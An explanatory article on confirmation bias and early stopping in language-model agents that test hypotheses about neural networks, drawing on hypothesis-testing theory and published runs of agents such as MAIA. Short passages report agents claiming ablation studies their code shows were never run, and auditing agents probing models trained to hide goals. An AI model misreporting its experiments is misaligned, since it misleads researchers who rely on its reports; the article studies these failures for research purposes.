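# Confirmation bias and early stopping in language-model agents that test hypotheses about neural networks

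## What is an interpretability agent, and how can it go wrong when testing a hypothesis?

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on a neural network to explain what the network, or some part of it, does. The network or part under study is called the target. Researchers give the model tools, such as a program that draws test images and another that reads values from inside the network. The model then chooses its own experiments, examines the results and writes a description. Researchers build such agents mainly because networks contain far too many parts for people to study by hand. *You and Your Research Agent* describes how staff at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used them in their own research over several months.

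These agents sometimes settle on an early hypothesis, run experiments that could only support it, disregard contrary results, or stop while another explanation is still possible. Psychologists define confirmation bias as seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis one already holds, and builders of interpretability agents have adopted the term.

### What the agent has to explain

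A neural network consists of layers of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer and outputs a number called its activation. In an image network, a neuron produces one activation for each region of the picture, and researchers often keep only the largest. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, an agent for vision networks that can access this largest value.

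Activation has no fixed scale, so an agent learns little from one number and has to compare inputs. In a late group of layers of the image classifier ResNet-152, pictures that matched MAIA's descriptions produced an average activation of 7.10, compared with 1.74 for pictures that did not match. In an early group, the averages were 0.78 and 0.69. Explaining a neuron means describing which inputs raise its activation, well enough to predict its response to new ones. Some agents instead explain features, which are recurring patterns of activity across many neurons that researchers extract with a second network, a sparse autoencoder.

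Explaining a function means finding the rule that maps its inputs to its outputs. The benchmark *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) includes a function that returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. An agent that answers "country to capital" has missed the South American exception.

A circuit is a group of components inside a network that together carry out one task, and explaining a component means stating its role in that task. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network that computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One component marks each "x" and another averages the marks. To check that the first component marks each "x", an agent can copy that component's activation from an "x" to another letter and see whether the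 output changes as if that letter were an "x".

The target can also be a whole model. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent used interpretability tools to guess that a language model recommended bottled water too often, and then checked. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also covers agents that don't look inside their target, but only write prompts, read the answers and adjust the next prompt. Their explanations don't show the mechanism behind the model's behaviour, but they are useful if they let people predict that behaviour in new cases.

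### The loop, on an imagined neuron

In the following invented run, an agent investigates a neuron in an image classifier. The neuron responds to stripes on any object, with activations between about 0 and 10, but the agent does not know this.

The agent begins by forming a hypothesis, usually from examples. MAIA can retrieve the 15 pictures in a large photo collection that most activate a neuron. If all 15 show zebras, the agent might guess that the neuron responds to zebras. Some agents have to propose more than one hypothesis. The agent that Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* had to write down three to five plausible hypotheses in every round.

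Next, the agent chooses inputs. A positive test is an input that should produce the effect if the current hypothesis is true, and a negative test is one that should not. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a negative test run by a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent. The hypothesis was that a feature represented recorded evidence, so the agent wrote sentences about music videos to see whether the word "video" alone would activate it.

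The tools then draw the pictures, run the network on them and return the activations, and the agent compares these with its predictions:

| Hypothesis held | Input | Kind of test | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras | Zebra on grassland | Positive | 9.1 |
| Zebras | Zebra in a stable | Positive | 8.8 |
| Zebras | Brown horse | Negative | 0.3 |
| Zebras | Striped shirt | Negative | 8.6 |
| Stripes | Striped awning | Positive | 8.4 |
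| Stripes | Leopard | Negative | 0.5 |
| Stripes | Checkerboard | Negative | 0.7 |

The striped shirt is a counterexample, a result that contradicts the current hypothesis. The agent drops "zebras" for "stripes", tests the new hypothesis with both kinds of input and stops. Real agents revise their hypotheses in much the same way. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had concluded a teddy-bear detector depended on educational settings. When the agent tested new images, the highest scores came from images of a child interacting with the bear, so it narrowed its explanation.

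Systems differ most in how a run ends. Haklay and colleagues' agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, stopped when it submitted a final hypothesis and requested no further experiment. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Khan and colleagues allow three hypotheses per component and keep the last one as tentative if none is supported. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) continues until its explanation passes every criterion or refinement stops. Li and colleagues' agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may finish once the target's average scores on new images with and without the supposed attribute differ enough. Its runs were limited to ten rounds, and most took two to four.

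An agent that follows a numerical rule can still stop too soon. For the imagined neuron, the hypothesis "zebras" would pass a comparison like Li and colleagues' if the pictures without zebras happened to contain no stripes.

### Why researchers plant the answer

If the agent had answered "zebras" after two zebra pictures, a reader of the trace (the full record of its reasoning, experiments and results) might have suspected that it stopped too soon. To confirm this, the reader would need to know how the neuron responds to pictures the agent never tried, and nobody fully knows that for a neuron in an ordinary trained network. Researchers therefore build targets around a behaviour they choose themselves, called a planted ground truth.

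Rott Shaham and colleagues made 85 synthetic neurons, programs that imitate a neuron by running an object detector and returning its confidence that a chosen concept is in the picture. One responds to stripes, while others respond to either of two concepts, or to one only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Khan and colleagues labelled 163 components in 84 small networks that follow known programs. Li and colleagues built 130 image recognisers with planted dependencies, and *AuditBench* (2026) has 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

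*AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) gives an example in which an agent finds that a synthetic neuron responds to "car", compares cars with planes and boats, and concludes that the neuron is selective for road transportation. This is too narrow, because the concept planted in the neuron is ground transportation, which also includes trains. On a natural neuron, the same answer would look complete because there would be no planted concept to check it against.

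Published human explanations are a poor standard for judging an agent's conclusions. Haklay and colleagues examined a component that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous word or word-piece. Across 150 texts, the component attended most to that position only 42% of the time. They also found that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the published account of one well-known circuit without running any experiments, so an agent's agreement with the literature may come from memory.

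Another substitute is to score a description by how well it predicts activations on new pictures. Rott Shaham and colleagues did this for natural neurons, using pictures that a language model devised from the competing descriptions. But if a neuron responds to striped shirts and none of the descriptions mention them, the test set probably won't include any.

Planted targets have two weaknesses: they are simpler than most of what a trained network learns, and the planting can be imperfect. In *FIND*, a language model, Vicuna-13B, implements many of the functions. It gave words that belonged to the planted concept an average score of 0.85 and unrelated words 0.08, where perfect planting would give 1 and 0.

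### Four failings

In the worst version of the zebra run, the agent considers only zebras, generates only images of zebras, sees only high activations and soon answers "zebras". This combines several separate failings, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, requiring negative tests will not help an agent that explains away their results.

Early fixation means sticking with one of the first hypotheses without generating serious alternatives. Imagine that the agent accepts the result for the striped shirt and changes its hypothesis to "zebras and striped shirts". A tiger scores high, so the agent adds tigers, and later it adds awnings. It runs negative tests and accounts for every counterexample, but it never looks for what the items on its list have in common, and its budget runs out before it submits a final answer. Parkhamchuk and Payne saw their agent get stuck in a similar way,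 refining bad hypotheses when it should have started over.

An agent can also run only positive tests and still do well. For example, it might start with a wider guess, "any bold pattern". A zebra scores 9.1, but a checkerboard and a leopard, which should also score high if the guess is right, reach only 0.7 and 0.5. The agent switches to "stripes", tries an awning and a shirt, gets high activations and stops. Every input was a positive test of the hypothesis the agent held at the time, yet the results ruled out both "any bold pattern" and "zebras". Running only positive tests misleads the agent when its guess is narrower than the truth, as "zebras" is.

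An agent disregards a counterexample when it leaves its hypothesis unchanged after a contrary result without a good reason. Discounting a result can be correct. If the shirt in the picture turned out to have a zebra printed on it, the high activation would be weak evidence against "zebras". But suppose the agent is considering both "zebras" and "stripes", prefers "zebras", and attributes the shirt's activation of 8.6 to a bad picture without looking at it. It then tests a horse, an awning and a leopard, abandons "zebras" because of the awning result, and correctly answers "stripes". The agent considered a rival hypothesis, ran negative tests and did not stop early, but it still disregarded a valid counterexample.

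*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a failure on a machine-learning task outside interpretability. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro declared a hypothesis refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on data that the agent had generated itself. The agent said it was plausible that its data might be harder than real data, but then dismissed this explanation on irrelevant grounds. An earlier version of the same data had yielded 100% accuracy.

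Premature stopping is giving a final answer while a rival explanation still fits every result and predicts something different. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses, "zebras" and "striped animals". A tiger scores high and a brown horse scores low, so the agent drops "zebras", answers "striped animals" and ends the run with budget left. It stopped too early, even though it considered two hypotheses, ran negative tests and rejected a hypothesis when it found a counterexample. "Stripes on anything" also fits all its results, and one picture of a striped shirt would have distinguished that hypothesis from "striped animals".

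Running more experiments does not guarantee a better explanation. In several runs, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent reached a correct explanation, kept refining it and finished with a worse one.

### Three faults that look the same in the final answer

An agent can also wrongly answer "zebras" without any of these failings. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* lists the quality of MAIA's image tools as a limit separate from its confirmation bias and premature conclusions. If the agent requests a striped shirt and the image generator draws a plain one, the activation will be low and the test will fail to rule out "zebras". The test was well chosen but the image was wrong, which anyone can see by opening it. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that such errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong answer.

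Agents that study circuits often write their own code to run tests, and an agent that designs good tests may not write code that works. Khan and colleagues had people rate the agents' test plans from 0 to 2 on 17 components. GPT-5.4 had the highest-rated plans, at 1.71, but only 52% of its code ran without error across the whole benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.24 for its plans, and 93% of its code ran.

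Sometimes the agent never thinks of the right hypothesis. It may properly test "zebras", "black-and-white animals", "hoofed animals" and "grassland", and use up its whole budget without thinking of stripes. Unlike an agent that fixates early, it leaves a trace with several serious rival hypotheses. Schwettmann and colleagues saw this problem in agents that had to pick inputs without any starting examples. The agents tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which are no help in identifying a function that responds only to arachnids. When the researchers supplied a few relevant words along with unrelated ones, GPT-4's success rate on functions of this type rose from 0.56 to 0.89.

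Lastly, an agent can report a weak finding with confidence. If the neuron's activation averaged 3.1 on zebra pictures and 2.8 on all others, "zebras" might still be the best description available, but saying flatly that the neuron detects zebras would hide how little it distinguishes them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), in which agents had to find features for a given concept, includes an example. An agent running on the model Sol submitted a feature for Portuguese text whose signal was so weak that it scored 3.97 on the benchmark's activation ranking, compared with 100 for the expert's choice.

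Some reports rest on even less evidence. The FAR.AI talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, which test a component by disabling it, when their code showed they had not. Khan and colleagues gave 31 circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It intervened on the network in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and inferred the task from the examples without loading the network in the other 4. It still identified the overall task 77% of the time, the same rate as the researchers' own agent, which had to test its hypotheses.

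## When can an experiment show that an explanation is wrong?

An experiment can refute a hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicts one result and the target produces another. For the imagined stripe neuron, the zebras and the brown horse all gave the results that the hypothesis "zebras" predicted, and only the striped shirt refuted it. Whether an input can refute a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis differs from the truth, and the agent has to choose its inputs before it knows what that difference is.

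The standard analysis of this problem comes from research on human reasoning. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) compares the set of inputs that the hypothesis covers, H, with the set that the target responds to, T. The hypothesis is correct if H and T are identical. Klayman and Ha developed the analysis for a number puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, but it works equally well for neurons once someone decides how high an activation must be to count as a response.

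### Which tests can refute which hypotheses

A hypothesis can be wrong because it covers an input that the target does not respond to, or because it omits an input that the target does respond to. A positive test takes an input from H, so it can expose only the inputs that the hypothesis wrongly covers. A negative test takes an input from outside H, so it can expose only omissions. If the results contain no errors, one such exposure is enough to refute the hypothesis. Two sets can relate to each other in five ways:

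| How H relates to T | Target responds to | Hypothesis | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H lies inside T | Trucks or trains | "Trains" | No | Yes, a truck |
| T lies inside H | Dogs with a leash | "Dogs" | Yes, a dog without a leash | No |
| H and T partly overlap | Dogs with a leash | "Dogs outdoors" | Yes, an unleashed dog outdoors | Yes, a leashed dog indoors |
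| H and T do not overlap | Dogs with a leash | "Leashes with no dog" | Yes, any leash with no dog | Yes, a leashed dog |
| H and T are identical | Dogs with a leash | "Dogs with a leash" | No | No |

H and T probably overlap when the agent starts from inputs that are known to activate the target. When H and T are identical, every test agrees with the hypothesis, but this agreement is not proof unless the agent can try every possible input. An agent that has run only positive tests of "trains" sees the same agreement as an agent with the right answer.

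### Two synthetic neurons

Both targets in the table are among the synthetic neurons that Rott Shaham and colleagues built. Suppose an agent studying the truck-and-train neuron guesses "trains". It tries a steam train, a freight train and a subway train, and all produce high activations. Testing more trains would never show the agent that it is wrong, because every train is in T. It needs a negative test, meaning a picture with no train in it, and only pictures of trucks would refute the hypothesis. Other pictures, such as an apple or a cathedral, produce low activations, as "trains" predicts.

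How the agent adds the truck also matters. If a picture contains both concepts, this neuron returns the average of the object detector's two confidence values. A train detected with confidence 0.9 next to a truck detected with confidence 0.5 gives 0.7, which is less than the 0.9 the train would give alone. An agent that tests trucks by inserting them into pictures of trains could therefore conclude that trucks lower the activation. Testing with a picture of a truck on an empty road avoids this problem.

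Suppose an agent studying the dog-and-leash neuron guesses "dogs". Cats, horses and empty leashes all produce low activations, so no negative test will contradict the guess. But if the agent runs a positive test by drawing a dog without a leash, it gets a low activation and has to give up "dogs". It still has to pick the right positive test, since an agent that keeps asking for "a dog on a walk" will probably keep getting leashes.

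So an agent that runs only positive tests can never correct "trains", but it can correct "dogs" with a single picture. Klayman and Ha call the preference for such tests the positive test strategy, and they argue that it is not in itself a confirmation bias. In their view, earlier writers had confused two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation". One is to test inputs that should not produce the effect. The other, which a good experimenter should do, is to test the inputs most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Both lead to trucks when the hypothesis is "trains", but they conflict when it is "dogs", because an agent that tests only non-dogs avoids every input that could refute the hypothesis.

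This makes bias harder to measure. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) use the I:C ratio, the number of negative (incompatible) tests divided by the number of positive (compatible) tests. They acknowledge that a positive test can refute a guess that is broader than the truth, but defend the measure on the grounds that their hidden rules are generally broad. That defence is only partly convincing. One of their starting examples, −9, 55, −71, fits both "all odd" and "the middle number is the largest". If the second is the hidden rule and a model guesses "all odd", the sequence 1, 3, 5 is a positive test that refutes the guess. Yet this useful test lowers the model's I:C ratio, which makes the model look more biased.

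### Why positive tests often find errors sooner

Suppose an agent can choose from 1,000 pictures, and the neuron responds to 100 of them. The hypothesis also covers 100 pictures, but the neuron responds to only 80 of those, so the hypothesis wrongly covers 20 pictures and omits another 20. A positive test, chosen at random from the 100 pictures the hypothesis covers, has a 20% chance of refuting it. A negative test, chosen at random from the other 900, has only about a 2% chance, because the 20 omissions are spread among nine times as many pictures.

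Klayman and Ha derive this result in general form. If H and T each contain a share p of all inputs, a random positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute the hypothesis as a random negative test. For p = 0.1 the factor is 9. At p = 0.5 the two are equally likely to refute it, and above that negative tests do better. Klayman and Ha argue that positive tests are a sensible default because people mostly investigate rare things, such as diseases. This reasoning also applies to dogs on leashes, which are rare in most collections of pictures.

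The result depends on H being about as large as T. Suppose instead that the hypothesis covers only 60 pictures, and the neuron responds to all of them and to 40 others. Then a positive test can never refute the hypothesis, while a random negative test does so about 4% of the time (40 in 940). An agent that bases its hypothesis on the 15 most activating pictures may well make it too narrow in this way, because it has seen only a small and unrepresentative part of T.

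The agent can start with pictures that are known to activate the neuron and check whether its hypothesis covers them, which finds omissions faster than drawing negative tests at random. In the original example, 20 of the 100 activating pictures fall outside the hypothesis, so each check has a 20% chance of refuting it, compared with 2% for a random negative test. Klayman and Ha include this kind of check in the positive test strategy. MAIA's tool for retrieving the 15 most activating pictures makes it easy. A single truck among them would refute "trains" before the agent had drawn anything. However, if the detector gives trains higher confidence scores than trucks, all 15 could show trains. Sampling from the whole range of high activations would be safer.

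The choice also depends on which error would do more harm. In Klayman and Ha's examples, a personnel director who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check the people judged competent. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid missing a case of a serious infectious disease should check the people who tested negative. Researchers who plan to disable a "train" neuron are in a similar position to the doctor, because they need to know what else the neuron responds to, so they need to test it on inputs without trains.

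### How much a test can teach

An agent often has several hypotheses in mind and considers some more likely than others. It then needs to know which test will do most to separate them. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, drew on Claude Shannon's theory of information to measure how much an experiment can be expected to teach someone who has assigned probabilities beforehand. The calculation starts from the agent's uncertainty, U, in bits:

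U = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Two equally likely hypotheses give an uncertainty of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of a test is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the result:

Gain = U(now) − Σ P(r) × U(after r)

The sum is over the possible results r, and P(r) is the probability of each result, given what the hypotheses predict and how likely each hypothesis is. Nelson, Tenenbaum and Movellan, in *Active inference in concept learning*, describe choosing experiments with the highest expected gain as a reasonable way to gather information.

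Suppose the agent studying the truck-and-train neuron gives "trains" a probability of 0.7, "trains or trucks" 0.2 and "all wheeled vehicles" 0.1. Its uncertainty is 1.16 bits. It can choose among four pictures:

| Picture | Hypotheses that predict a high activation | Probability of a high activation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | All three | 1.0 | 0 bits |
| Truck | "Trains or trucks", "all wheeled vehicles" | 0.3 | 0.88 bits |
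| Car | "All wheeled vehicles" | 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
| Apple | None | 0 | 0 bits |

All three hypotheses predict a high activation for a train, so the probabilities stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 however many trains the agent tries. The truck has a 70% chance of producing a low activation, which would leave only "trains" and no uncertainty. It has a 30% chance of producing a high activation, which would rule out "trains" and raise the other two probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3, leaving 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.28 bits. Subtracting this from the initial 1.16 bits gives an expected gain of 0.88 bits.

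The apple is a negative test of "trains", but it is just as useless as another train. The order of the useful tests also matters. If the agent starts with the truck, it needs 1.3 tests on average to identify the right hypothesis among the three, because it needs the car only when the truck produces a high activation. If it starts with the car, it needs 1.9 tests on average.

Klayman and Ha give an example of an uninformative question from research on how people judge personality. To find out whether someone is an extrovert, people tend to ask what that person would do to liven up a party. The question is uninformative because introverts and extroverts give similar answers, not because it asks about extroverted behavior. "Are you shy?" likewise asks about an introverted trait, but it separates the two groups much better.

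The formula uses the agent's probabilities as given, which is a weakness if the agent is overconfident. If it gives "trains" a probability of 0.98 and the two rivals 0.01 each, the expected gain from the truck drops from 0.88 to 0.14 bits. The truck would refute the hypothesis as decisively as before, but the agent has much less reason to try it. An agent that fixates early can therefore follow the formula correctly and still put off the test that would correct it.

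### What to test when the list of rivals is incomplete

If all the rival explanations are known and equally likely, the best yes-or-no test is one for which half of them predict "yes". Navarro and Perfors show this in *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy* for a learner who has to identify a hidden rule. With 32 equally likely hypotheses, a test that splits them evenly yields 1 bit of information on average, the most a yes-or-no test can, while a test for which only one hypothesis predicts "yes" yields 0.2 bits.

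A learner usually has only a few of the possible hypotheses in mind and cannot tell which test would split the full set. Suppose there are 32 hypotheses and each covers a tenth of all inputs. A random input then fits about 3 of them and yields 0.45 bits of information. An input chosen to fit the one hypothesis the learner has in mind fits about 4 in total and yields 0.54 bits. If the learner has five hypotheses in mind, an input that fits all five fits about 8 in total and yields 0.81 bits. Positive tests help here because most inputs fit almost none of the hypotheses. Navarro and Perfors conclude that positive testing is close to optimal as long as hypotheses cover, on average, fewer than half of all inputs and the learner cannot list every rival. As the list becomes more complete, the learner should switch to tests that split it.

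Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking Confirmation Is Rational for Deterministic Hypotheses*, prove a stronger result for a narrower case. If each hypothesis makes a single prediction about the next event in a sequence, the best strategy is to test the event that the current hypothesis predicts. This holds whether the aim is to gain the most information or to have the best chance of refuting the hypothesis.

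None of this helps the agent that tests only trains. In their simplest case, Navarro and Perfors assume that the inputs covered by one hypothesis are unrelated to those covered by another. Positive testing works well under that assumption, but it fails when every rival is a broader version of the current guess. For example, "trains", "trains or trucks" and "all wheeled vehicles" are nested, so a picture of a train fits all three and cannot distinguish them. After seeing a handful of similar examples, an agent should consider these broader rivals first.

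### When results contain errors

So far, a single contrary result has been enough to refute a hypothesis. Suppose instead that one picture in ten gives the wrong result, because the image generator drew the wrong thing or the detector missed it. The expected information gain from testing the truck then falls from 0.88 to 0.46 bits. A high activation lowers the probability of "trains" from 0.70 to 0.21 rather than eliminating it, and a second truck with a high activation lowers it to 0.03.

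The second truck image helps this much only if its errors are independent of those in the first. If the generator puts a train in the background whenever the agent asks for a truck, more truck images will repeat the mistake, and the agent would learn more by looking at the picture.

Klayman and Ha find that their advice changes little when results contain errors. The agent should still prefer the kind of test more likely to contradict the hypothesis, after subtracting the contradictions that even the best possible hypothesis would produce. Errors do change the value of a passed test. Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.3 and chooses a test that the hypothesis will pass 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Passing raises the probability to 0.79, and failing lowers it to 0.05. Passing is the less likely result, and it changes the probability about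 twice as much as failing does. A passed test can therefore be strong evidence for a hypothesis that could easily have failed it.

### When to stop

Schwettmann and colleagues' benchmark includes a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The guess "country to capital" is too broad, so a positive test can refute it. Any country counts as a positive test, but only 12 of roughly 195 reveal the exception.

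Suppose the agent tries four countries at random, close to the average of 4.1 exchanges that GPT-4 had with the benchmark's functions in 2023. Each test has a 183/195 chance of missing the exception, so all four miss it with probability (183/195)⁴, or about 78%. The agent would then see four correct capitals and could easily consider the matter settled. For a 95% chance of finding the exception, it would need 48 random tests, or 42 if it never repeated a country.

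An agent that tries one country from each inhabited continent is certain to find the exception with only six tests. These tests do better because the agent has thought of a specific type of rival explanation, "the rule changes on one continent", and chosen an input to check each version of it. The same six tests would find an exception for Asia, which the benchmark also uses. They could miss an exception for landlocked countries, because the agent might choose six countries with a coast.

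The benchmark's numeric functions allow a similar comparison. Some of them return random values instead of the correct output within an interval 5 to 20 units long, and the agent's instructions mention this possibility. Suppose such an interval lies somewhere in a range of 200 units. An agent that tests a point every 5 units is certain to hit it within 41 tests. An agent that picks points at random needs 119 tests for a 95% chance of hitting a 5-unit interval.

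The number of experiments is therefore a poor guide to when an agent should stop. A better rule is for the agent to list the serious alternatives to its current answer and, for each one, look for an input on which it predicts a different result from that answer. The agent then runs those tests and removes the hypotheses that fail. It may stop when every alternative has either failed a test or predicts the same result as the current answer on every input the agent could try, because no available test then has any expected information gain. If results contain errors, the agent can stop when the combined probability of the remaining alternatives falls below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%.

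When the budget runs out before the agent has ruled out every rival explanation, it can still report which ones remain. "Trains or trucks, other vehicles not tested" is more useful than "trains or trucks", because the reader then knows which picture to try next.

This rule covers only the rivals that the agent has thought of. Rott Shaham and colleagues also describe a synthetic neuron that responds to trains or musical instruments. Suppose an agent studies this neuron with the same three hypotheses as before, all about vehicles. A truck produces a low activation, which leaves only "trains", now with a probability of 1. The agent then calculates an expected gain of 0 for every further test, even a picture of a violin, which would have refuted "trains", so it stops with the wrong answer.

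The agent could reserve some probability for "something else". This would stop it from becoming certain, but "something else" makes no definite predictions, so the agent cannot use the formula to choose which picture to try. *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2019) sets out nine open challenges for the theory that people choose their experiments as a good scientist would. Such a theory is hard to apply when an inquiry begins without a list of hypotheses, as many do.

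Inputs that the agent did not choose with a hypothesis in mind offer some protection. If instruments appear in 1% of a varied collection of pictures, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sorting the collection by activation is much quicker, because the instruments should then appear near the top, among the trains. If the collection contains no instruments, the agent will not find the missing half of the explanation with either method.

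## What have agents that study networks been seen to do?

Researchers have seen interpretability agents stop after one striking result, return repeatedly to an early idea, and submit descriptions that their own data contradicted. Most of these reports describe individual runs. When researchers report figures, they usually measure how often an agent reached the right answer, but an agent can miss the right answer for reasons unrelated to bias. All these agents ran on models released between 2023 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for the models in use at the end of 2026.

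### Short runs and missed exceptions

The benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues released in 2023 contains more than 2,000 planted functions. Of these, 1,000 take numbers, 1,000 take strings of text and 200 score how closely a word relates to one or two hidden concepts. The rest are relations such as country to capital. An agent could run a function on any inputs, several at once, and decided when to answer. GPT-4 did best of the four models tested but failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

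| Model (2023) | Mean exchanges with the function | Numeric functions | String functions | Concept functions | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-70b | 1.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

For numeric and string functions, the table gives the share that the agent's code reproduced. The concept and relation scores come from a multiple-choice test in which a second model read the agent's description and tried to pick the matching example out of three, so guessing scores about 0.33. Both Llama-2 models did no better than guessing on concepts.

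The models that experimented longer also scored higher on most tasks, but they were stronger models to begin with. The Llama-2 average of 1.4 exchanges is also hard to interpret as early stopping, because those models often made up a function's outputs without running it. In addition, one exchange can include many tests. GPT-4 tried every whole number from −50 to 50 in a single exchange.

GPT-4 tended to get a function's overall behaviour right but miss small exceptions, such as a short interval in which a numeric function returns different values. The scoring penalizes this mistake only lightly, if at all. For a relation with an exception, only two of the ten test questions concern the exception, so an agent that misses it can still get the other eight right. For a numeric function, the agent's code passes if its mean squared error between −128 and 128 is below 10% of the function's mean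 square. The benchmark fills a corrupted interval with values close to the function's average, so an agent that missed only an interval 5 to 20 units long would have an error of at most about 2% to 9% by this measure, and would often pass. GPT-4 may therefore have missed more exceptions than its scores show.

GPT-4's score on the string functions depended heavily on the scoring method. Its verbal descriptions passed the multiple-choice test 82% of the time, but its code reproduced the outputs exactly for only 23% of the functions. Many of its answers were roughly right but needed more testing to become exact.

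### Narrow search

Some of these failures began with the first inputs, which is why a few relevant example words helped GPT-4 so much on concept functions. With ten scored examples, two of them related to the concept, it did as well without running a single experiment of its own as it did when it could experiment afterwards:

| Model and task | Own experiments only | Examples only | Examples, then experiments |
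|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5, concepts | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, relations | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that these agents are limited by how broadly they search. If none of the first words an agent tests are related to the concept, it sees only scores near zero and has no promising hypothesis to be biased towards. Telling it to look for counterexamples would therefore not help much. It may still have stopped too early, since it chose when to answer.

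GPT-4 did best on relations when it was given examples and could also run experiments, probably because a pair such as Germany and Berlin shows the relation immediately, but finding that the function fails for a whole continent takes more tests.

### One underwater picture

The clearest published example of premature stopping comes from MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues ran on GPT-4V in 2024. In one run, MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more strongly than the neuron's 15 most activating photographs did. It took the image as typical of what the neuron responds to, ran no further experiments and submitted a description that fitted it too closely.

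The label was too narrow, and positive tests cannot correct that error. More underwater pictures would probably have scored high too. MAIA needed to test a picture without water that shared something else with the first underwater picture, such as its colours or shapes. If any of the 15 photographs showed a scene on land, its high activation was already a counterexample to the new label. A record activation shows that a picture contains something the neuron responds to strongly, but one result cannot show which of the picture's many properties that is.

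MAIA's software may have made the mistake more likely. Its logging tool could add an instruction to continue experimenting when activations fell below a threshold based on the retrieved photographs. A picture that produced higher activations than the photographs would not trigger that instruction. Li and colleagues gave their 2025 agent a stricter instruction, to finish only when "confident in your hypothesis after proving it in multiple experiments". An agent that had generated ten underwater pictures could still conclude that it had met this condition.

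Rott Shaham and colleagues write that MAIA "sometimes" stops in this way. They give an example but no rate, and a rate could not be calculated from their main score for natural neurons. For each description, a language model picks the seven generated pictures that fit it best and seven that are unrelated. The score is the neuron's average activation on the pictures that fit. A label that is too narrow scores well because all seven of these pictures activate the neuron. It looks worse only if the neuron also responds to some of the unrelated pictures.

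Eight human interpretability researchers used the same tools on a quarter of the neurons. They made a median of 7 interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 on the difficult ones. On the synthetic neurons, paid judges who compared both sets of labels with the planted concept still preferred MAIA's 53% of the time. About half of the 85 synthetic neurons respond to a single concept, such as "pizza" or "tail", and for those an agent can stop after its first good guess without much harm.

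Results for natural neurons were more mixed. In the third of four groups of layers in the image classifier ResNet-152, pictures that matched the human descriptions produced an average activation of 2.59, against 0.58 for unrelated pictures. Pictures that matched MAIA's descriptions averaged 1.28, against 0.70 for unrelated ones. The human figures cover only about six neurons in that group, so the gap between the human and MAIA results is weak evidence at best. In the fourth group, the two sets of results were much closer.

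MAIA tested rival explanations when its task described them. Rott Shaham and colleagues gave it 50 neurons from a network trained to recognise four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed usually appeared against one kind of background. The instructions explained the difference between a neuron that detects a breed and one that depends on the background. MAIA often generated images of all four breeds in several settings. If the photographs that most activated a neuron shared a background, it checked whether the background was responsible.

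The agent judged 22 of the 50 neurons to be reliable. A classifier using only those 22 correctly labeled 83.7% of test pictures with the backgrounds mixed up, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for a classifier using 22 neurons selected by a standard statistical method. The researchers did not repeat the task without the explanation, so its contribution is unknown. But the agent that stopped at one underwater picture could evidently design tests that separate two hypotheses.

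### Early ideas in long audits

Giving an agent more time does not by itself prevent fixation. In July 2025, Anthropic described an agent that had to uncover a goal that a language model had been trained to keep secret. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs. Anthropic names fixation on early hypotheses as one of the agent's weaknesses. According to *AuditBench*, three out of four human teams had earlier solved the same puzzle.

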